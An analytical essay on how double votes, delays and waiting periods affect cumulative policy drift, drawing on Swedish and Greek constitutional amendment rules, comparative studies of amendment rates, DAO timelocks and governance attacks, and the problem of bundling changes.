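Requiring a second vote doesn't necessarily reduce drift, even though it gives opponents another chance to defeat a change. Suppose there are 100 proposals to move policy one unit forward and 100 to move it one unit back, and voters approve 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. With a single vote, 60 forward and 40 backward changes pass, a net drift of 20 units. If the second vote has the same odds and is independent of the first, 36 and 16 pass. The net drift is still 20, although path length has fallen from 100 to 52.

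In general, if one vote approves a share p of forward proposals and a share q of backward ones, the net drift per pair of proposals changes from p − q to:

p² − q² = (p − q)(p + q)

The second vote therefore reduces drift only if p + q is less than 1, that is, if the average proposal is more likely to fail than to pass. With approval rates of 30% and 10%, it cuts the drift from 20 units to 8. With rates of 90% and 30%, it raises the drift from 60 to 72, because it blocks more corrections than proposals that add to the drift. If the same majority wins the election and votes the same way again, the second vote only delays the changes.

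### Sweden and Greece

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, can amend the constitution only by passing the same text twice. The second vote must wait until a newly elected parliament has assembled, as Eka explains in *Att ändra grundlag med hjälp av parlamentariska kommittéer*. The Riksdag's *Vilande grundlagsändringar* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as protecting democracy by leaving time for reflection. It lists seven amendments that had passed their first vote and were waiting for the 2026 election. The wait varied between amendments, according to dates from the Riksdag and from Karpmyr's *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar* (2026).

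| Amendment | First vote | Second vote | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of parliamentary ombudsmen | June 2023 | 4 November 2026 | About 41 months |
| Ban on Holocaust denial | May 2024 | 4 November 2026 | About 30 months |
| Harder amendment rules and more independent courts | October 2025 | 4 November 2026 | 13 months |
| Abortion, citizenship and freedom of association | May 2026 | 11 November 2026 | Under 6 months |

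The wait between the two votes depends on how soon an election comes, so a controversial amendment can get much less time than a technical one. The new parliament approved the three amendments before it on 4 November. Johansson (2026) reports in *Ja till ändring av grundlagen* that it again approved every amendment put to the vote on 11 November. The Riksdag's constitution committee had scheduled six of the seven amendments to take effect on 1 January 2027. First votes spread over three years thus led to changes on a single day, so nobody will see how one works before the next begins.

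One of these amendments suggests that Swedish politicians no longer thought the double vote was enough. The Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026) reports that from April 2027, at least half of all members will have to approve an amendment in the first vote and two-thirds in the second. Until then, a narrow majority that survives an election can pass both votes. The Sweden Democrats voted against the reform, but five other parties alone supplied 243 votes, which would have met the new two-thirds requirement of 233 out of 349 seats.

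The stricter rule also creates a ratchet. Any amendment that a narrow majority adopted before April 2027 will need two-thirds to repeal it.

Most of the time for reflection came before the first vote. According to the Riksdag, the government set up an inquiry into the amendment rules in February 2020, and it reported in March 2023. The first vote followed in October 2025. Preparation took more than five and a half years, compared with 13 months between the votes.

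In Greece, two successive parliaments have to approve a constitutional revision, one by three-fifths and the other by a simple majority. The constitution then forbids another revision for five years. Greece completed revisions in 1986, 2001, 2008 and 2019, so the shortest interval was about seven years. The five-year limit may have had little effect on this pace, since finding the votes took longer anyway.

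### Whether amendment rules predict amendment rates

Two countries' experience can't show how often they would have amended their constitutions under easier rules. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing many countries, but their results conflict.

Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, studied 790 past and present constitutions. They found that "amendment culture", which they measured by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, predicted the amendment rate better than the amendment rule did. No feature of the rules had a statistically significant effect. Constitutions that required votes in more than one parliamentary session tended to have higher amendment rates, though countries that amend often may have more reason to adopt such a requirement.

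Tsebelis objects that many of these constitutions belonged to dictatorships, where the written rules may not bind anyone. He also argues that including a country's past amendment rate in the model can hide the effect of its amendment rule. Countries often keep the same rule when they replace a constitution, so the past rate may partly reflect the rule itself.

Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, also question the measure. They found that the previous constitution's amendment rate was not a robust predictor once they included direct measures of national culture, such as individualism. Those cultural measures have problems too, because they originally came from surveys of IBM employees in the 1960s and 1970s.

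Tsebelis built an index of how hard each of 94 democratic constitutions is to amend. It adds up the majorities an amendment needs, so one simple majority in parliament counts as 0.5. Constitutions one standard deviation harder to amend had amendment rates about a third of a standard deviation lower. This is good evidence that rules matter, but they account for only about 11% of the variation in amendment rates between countries. Easy rules allow frequent amendment but don't cause it. India and Spain score about the same, yet India amends its constitution more than ten times as often.

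The index provides little information about delays in particular. Tsebelis adds 0.5 for a second simple-majority vote after an election but only 0.01 for a delay alone, the same as for a quorum rule. He chose these weights in advance, so his result does not show that a second vote is fifty times as effective as a delay.

The evidence has two further weaknesses when applied to cumulative drift. Tsebelis found the clearest relationship for the amendments that experts on each country rated most significant, whereas drift consists of small ones. He also measured the share of years in which a country amended its constitution, so seven amendments in one year count the same as one. A rule that led governments to save up their amendments would therefore appear to reduce change, even if the number of amendments stayed the same.

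### Execution delays on blockchains

Many blockchain organisations use a timelock, which holds an approved decision for a set time before the software carries it out. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) explains that members can use this time to inspect the decision, but that a timelock cannot stop a harmful one unless somebody also has the power to intervene.

*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) examines ten attempts to take over organisations by buying voting tokens. In each of the five that failed, a trusted party could veto proposals or refuse to certify them. At Yuan Finance, someone had a veto but didn't use it, and the attack succeeded.

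A delay also does not help if nobody reviews the proposal during it. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) describes an attack on Synthetify in October 2023, in which a proposal to seize the organisation's assets met no opposition during a seven-day vote because no members were taking part. In an attack on another organisation, YAM, the proposal was described as returning rewards to the treasury but its code transferred control to the attacker, so a longer delay would have helped only if someone had read the code.

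In at least one case, a delay probably prevented an approved change. In July 2024, token holders of the lending service Compound narrowly approved a transfer of about $24 million in tokens to a vault run by a group of investors. Before the transfer took effect, opponents offered to negotiate over a new way of paying token holders, and the group cancelled it. The delay gave the opponents time to bargain, though the group could have refused.

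All of these were attempts to take a lot at once. Someone with a veto is much less likely to use it against a small monthly payment, even if the payments eventually add up to the same amount.

### Emergencies, postponed reforms and bundling

Most systems need an exemption for urgent cases, when delay is dangerous. Finland also requires an election between two votes on a constitutional amendment, but parliament can skip the wait if five-sixths of those voting declare the matter urgent. In 2018 it used this procedure to narrow the protection of private communications, so that new intelligence laws would not have to wait for the 2019 election. The five-sixths threshold is a strong safeguard against a government acting alone, but it is much weaker when most parties share the same fear.

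Another solution is to authorise emergency powers in advance. The Riksdag's *Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap (vilande grundlagsförslag m.m.)* (2026) describes an amendment that lets parliament, by a qualified majority, give the government special powers to issue regulations in a serious peacetime crisis. The amendment went through two votes and an election, but the regulations won't have to. Johansson reports criticism that the amendment could allow future abuse of power. Such powers could also outlast the crisis, as Higgs argued many have. One remedy is to let urgent changes take effect at once and expire unless they later pass the normal procedure.

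Slowing a series also postpones its benefits. Suppose a government has twelve useful reforms ready to adopt, one a month. If each reform is delayed by a year, the public loses one year of each, or 12 reform-years. With a one-year gap between reforms, the first arrives on time but the twelfth arrives about ten years late, and the public loses about 60 reform-years. The gap is the only one of the three rules that slows drift for long, but it also postpones benefits by far the most. If it applies to repeals too, a harmful change may have to stay in place until the next date when a change is allowed.

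A government that may make only one change a year has a reason to bundle twelve changes into one bill. If the cap on the size of each change applies to the whole bill, bundling gains the government nothing. Without a cap, the waiting period limits how often policy changes but not how much. Greece's 2001 constitutional revision, the first in 15 years, changed almost 80 articles.

Bundling a bad change with a good one can also get the bad one approved. Suppose a futarchy requires a forecast gain of at least 2 points, and someone combines a reform that raises the forecast by 5 points with a favour to a company that lowers it by 2. The package gains 3 points and passes, although the favour would have failed by itself.

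Sweden's amendment on abortion shows the same difficulty. The Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026) describes one proposal that made abortion a constitutional right, let the state revoke citizenship from some dual nationals, and allowed legal restrictions on associations engaged in serious crime for gain. According to the Riksdag's *KU säger ja till grundlagsändringar om abort, medborgarskap och föreningsfrihet* (2026), the Left and Green parties objected that the citizenship provision went too far. By then, parliament could only accept or reject the whole package, because the second vote has to be on the same text as the first. The government could have proposed separate amendments and put them through the waiting period at the same time, but once it had combined the three subjects, the double vote made them harder to separate.

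One advantage of bundling is that opponents who would have ignored twelve small changes may resist a large one. An institution can keep this advantage by letting legislators vote on each part separately, as the Greek parliament does with constitutional articles, and applying the step cap to the combined changes that take effect on the same day.
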